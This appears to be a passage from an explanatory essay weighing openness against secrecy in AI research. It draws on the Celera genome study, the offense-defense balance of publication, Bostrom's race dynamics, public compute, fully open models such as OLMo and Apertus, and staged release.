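The race to read the human genome is a second test. Beginning in 1990, the public project put every gene it sequenced in the public domain, and from 1996 it posted the data within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, entered the race in 1998 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data freely, but companies had to pay for it and negotiate a licence for any product. Celera lost this control over each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, which happened for all of them by 2003.

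Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared other genes with the 1,682 that Celera had held. By 2009 the average Celera gene had appeared in 1.2 publications linking it to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had a diagnostic test, while 5.4% of the others did.

Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased once Celera lost control of it, and whether genes that Celera held for longer attracted less research. Both comparisons supported the first result. She estimated that Celera's control had reduced later research and products by 20 to 30%, even though everyone knew it would end within two years.

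Patents on genes seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had no important effect on later research or investment. The harm may therefore depend on the terms a particular owner sets, which makes it risky to apply the 20 to 30% figure to AI.

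Celera's arrival may have sped up the public project, which moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003, so Williams did not claim that the world would have been better off without the company. She suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum and put its gene sequences in the public domain. A government could buy an AI training method on the same terms, though it would face Arrow's problem of judging an idea's value before seeing it.

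### When does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether publishing knowledge that is both useful and dangerous increases or reduces deliberate misuse. They compare how much publication would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. For each group, they ask whether its members would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. For defenders, they also ask whether an effective defence exists and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

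Suppose a researcher publishes a method for imitating voices. An intelligence service might have worked it out already, and an amateur might not understand the paper. A gang of fraudsters with competent engineers would gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what the researcher releases. A paper mostly helps skilled readers, code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help people who cannot pay for training.

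Computer security experts often favour disclosure because defenders can act on it quickly. A company that learns of a flaw can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Disclosure is less useful to defenders in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and owners could solve the problem completely only by giving up master keys. Disclosing the design of a uranium centrifuge is worse still, because it helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour protect itself.

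Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Automatic detection also has limits. The team behind Grover, a program that writes fake news for researchers to study, found that articles that got past one detector were harder to detect afterwards. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring ordinary calls.

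They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They also rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish anyway. If every researcher reasons that way, everyone publishes, so they advised each researcher to ask what rule the whole field should follow.

The best reply is that publication also has economic and scientific benefits, which Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out and which could outweigh the harm from misuse. Their reasoning also supports publication more strongly for some newer dangers. Much of the current worry about frontier models concerns hacking, where defenders who learn of a flaw can often fix it. But hospitals and water companies may run old software for years after a fix exists, so defenders benefit most if they get the knowledge some time before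 attackers do.

### The cost of a release that nobody can undo

A company can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so waiting is valuable when tests may soon reveal a danger. Suppose that releasing a model six months earlier is worth $40 million to its users, and that testing during those months has a 5% chance of revealing a danger that would cause $2 billion of harm. Waiting costs users $40 million but avoids an expected loss of $100 million. If the tests had less than a 2% chance of revealing the danger, the delay would be a mistake.

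Supporters of open weights reply that developers can make a model safer before releasing it. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data they used to train models. The models still had little knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on such text. However, they could use dangerous information included in a question, and developers cannot easily remove a skill like hacking, which builds on ordinary programming.

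### Would openness make the race more dangerous?

Bostrom expects openness to spread existing techniques a little faster in the short term, which he thinks is probably good. Over a longer period, a laboratory that chooses to publish probably speeds up progress, but a rule forcing every laboratory to publish might reduce how much they invest. Some of the incentive to invest would remain, because inventors are the first to use their own ideas and researchers like working for employers that let them publish. He could not say whether such a rule would speed up AI research or slow it down.

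His main worry concerns AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the leader. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. A leader that is two years ahead has time to do this, but one that is only two months ahead may expect a less careful competitor to overtake it, and so might skip the work. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

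The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* argues that open research lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace of AI development. In its example, a careful Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence but delays building it until she can test it. If she has put her findings on the internet, Dr. Amoral can download them and start his supercomputer at once.

One reply to Bostrom's argument is that Dr. Amoral needs a very expensive supercomputer, and few people own one. A better reply is that secrecy hasn't given the leading laboratories much time. They have withheld most of their methods since 2023, yet open-weight models have trailed them by only about four to eight months on most tests, and closed competitors often trail by less. Dr. Good's six months would use up most of such a lead. But publishing the remaining secrets might shrink the lead further, so this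 reply weakens Bostrom's argument without defeating it.

Bostrom also describes how openness could make AI developers less likely to race. They have less reason to rush if they expect to share the benefits whoever wins, but to reassure them, the leader must make a promise it cannot later break. A policy of publishing until the research becomes dangerous would avoid some of the risk, but it would not reassure anyone because the leader could still stop sharing. OpenAI chose a name that suggested openness and later withheld GPT-4's method, so its competitors have little reason to trust a similar promise today.

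He distinguishes openness about technical methods from other kinds. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good, and he generally welcomes openness about a laboratory's goals and how it makes decisions. A laboratory can share both kinds of information without giving competitors a better way to train a model.

### Do free ideas serve whoever owns the most computers?

Published efficiency gains help large companies as well as small ones, and may help the large ones more. Bostrom noted in 2017 that when everyone has the same ideas, leadership depends on hardware, which mostly belongs to people and governments that are already rich.

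He noted that openness can also have the opposite effect and help small groups compete with large ones. Suppose an advance requires three separate discoveries, and a large group has an 80% chance of making each one within a year, while a small group has a 20% chance. If each group must make all three alone, their chances are 51% and 0.8%, so the large group is 64 times as likely to succeed. If other people have already published the first two, the chances are 80% and 20%, so the large group is only four times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore helps small groups when ideas are the main obstacle, but helps rich groups when the main obstacle is computing power. Frontier training has become so expensive since 2017 that computing power now looks like the larger obstacle.

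The Bell study supports this objection to publishing ideas alone. Free patents helped companies that could reach customers without Bell, but not those that needed Bell's network. A start-up with a free training method may be like the companies that needed Bell's network if it has to rent chips from a competitor.

Supporters of openness can answer that secrecy would leave the start-up worse off, because it would lack both the chips and the method. That is a good reason to publish, but the start-up would still need computers or a finished model to become a serious competitor.

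### Public computers

Several governments have begun to provide computing for research. In January 2023 an American task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. The American government opened a smaller pilot in 2024, and companies donated some of the computing. For comparison, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

Britain's Isambard-AI opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the machine would take about 27 days to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and more than seven years to complete one of 5 × 10²⁶, the size that Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The European Union has planned "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. At the same speed per chip, one of these could finish the larger run in about five months.

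Nobody else could use a public computer while it was training a very large model. The officials who run it therefore have to choose between one such model and hundreds of smaller projects, and research councils normally choose the smaller projects. This suits academics, who mostly want to study models or test ideas on a modest scale, but it does not give the public a frontier model. A government that wanted one would have to reserve an entire data centre for it, replace the chips every few years and hire staff whom private laboratories can pay millions.

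### What OLMo and Apertus can do

A *fully open* model comes with its training data, code and methods as well as its weights. Outsiders can repeat the training run, or change one part of it and see the effect, which they cannot do with weights alone.

The best-known American examples are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the institute $152 million to build open models for science. The institute released Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters, that November. Its largest reasoning model solved about three-quarters of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, slightly fewer than DeepSeek's much larger R1 had ten months earlier. The institute also offers a tool that matches a model's answers to passages in its training data, so researchers can check whether the model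 copied a claim from them.

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and they trained it on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. Researchers estimate training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one-eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The larger Apertus model scored about as well on general language tests as the Llama model of the same size that Meta had released 14 months earlier.

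The Swiss team left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even when they asked after the text had been collected. A fully open laboratory has to show everybody what data it used, so it can't use doubtful data and hope that nobody finds out, as a closed one can. That makes the model easier to trust and may make it slightly weaker.

Both projects show that a public institution or a charity can build a useful model and explain every step. They do little to prevent a few companies from controlling the strongest models, because their models are much smaller and arrive later. The projects would be more valuable if the leading companies stopped releasing weights, since researchers would then still have a modern model to study.

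### A laboratory run by several countries

Several countries could share the cost of a larger project, which proponents often call a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's 25 member states pay according to their national income, but each has one vote on its council. Its founding convention forbids work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. In 1993 CERN put the basic software of the World Wide Web in the public domain. Anybody could build on it, and companies such as Google later made large profits from doing so without owing CERN anything.

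A joint AI laboratory could reduce the pressure to race because, as Bostrom argues, countries that expected a share of the benefits would lose less if somebody else finished first. He suggests aligning developers' interests through joint research ventures and by having developers own shares in one another.

CERN's rules would be difficult to copy. Particle physicists rarely discover anything that a member could immediately sell or use as a weapon, so the members lose little by publishing everything. An AI laboratory would produce weights that each government might want for its own use. CERN also spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, far less than a frontier laboratory needs, and the largest contributors to a more expensive project would probably demand more than one vote. Private laboratories would continue to compete unless governments restricted them, and a laboratory without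 competitors would concentrate power, as a national project would. For now, a shared laboratory seems more realistic for safety research and fully open models than for the most powerful systems.

### Between open and closed

The Bell and genome studies favour openness for ordinary methods. The strongest arguments for caution concern a smaller number of dangerous results, and released model weights, which nobody can take back. Developers can publish ordinary methods and still delay some results, release models in stages or sell access to a model while keeping its weights.

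| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Who usually decides now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | The full method, some months later | The laboratory | The delay may protect only its profits |
| Staged release | Smaller or safer versions first | The developer | Others may build the full version in the meantime |
| Access without weights | Use of the model through the internet | The company, subject to government orders | Users can lose access at any time |

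Delaying a release is useful only if somebody uses the time. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, where researchers give a company time to fix a flaw. But OpenAI had no single company to warn about fake text and no fix to wait for. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full version, to show that the delay was futile. Their copy shows that others could catch up quickly, but researchers could still use the months of delay to look for misuse.

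A company that keeps a model's weights to itself can watch for abuse, block a customer and fix a fault for all users at once. It can also raise prices or forbid research it dislikes, and officials can cut users off, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access through the internet spreads the use of AI but leaves control with the company and the government. Some safety work, such as examining a model's internal calculations, requires deeper access, which researchers now have to request from the company whose model they want to examine.

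An independent body could make some of these decisions. It could hear from the laboratory and from outsiders, approve a delay for a fixed period, and require a new reason for each extension. Its members would need to see the secret method, so laboratories would worry about leaks. They would also need enough technical knowledge to judge the danger, and many people with that knowledge work for the laboratories or hope to.

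Funders can set publication rules before the research produces sensitive results, as the Human Genome Project did with its 24-hour limit for releasing sequence data and as the US government began to do after the H5N1 dispute. A public AI project could promise to publish its methods by default and name in advance the kinds of results that would need review before publication. Private laboratories that fund their own research have made no such promise, and US law does not generally require them to publish their methods.
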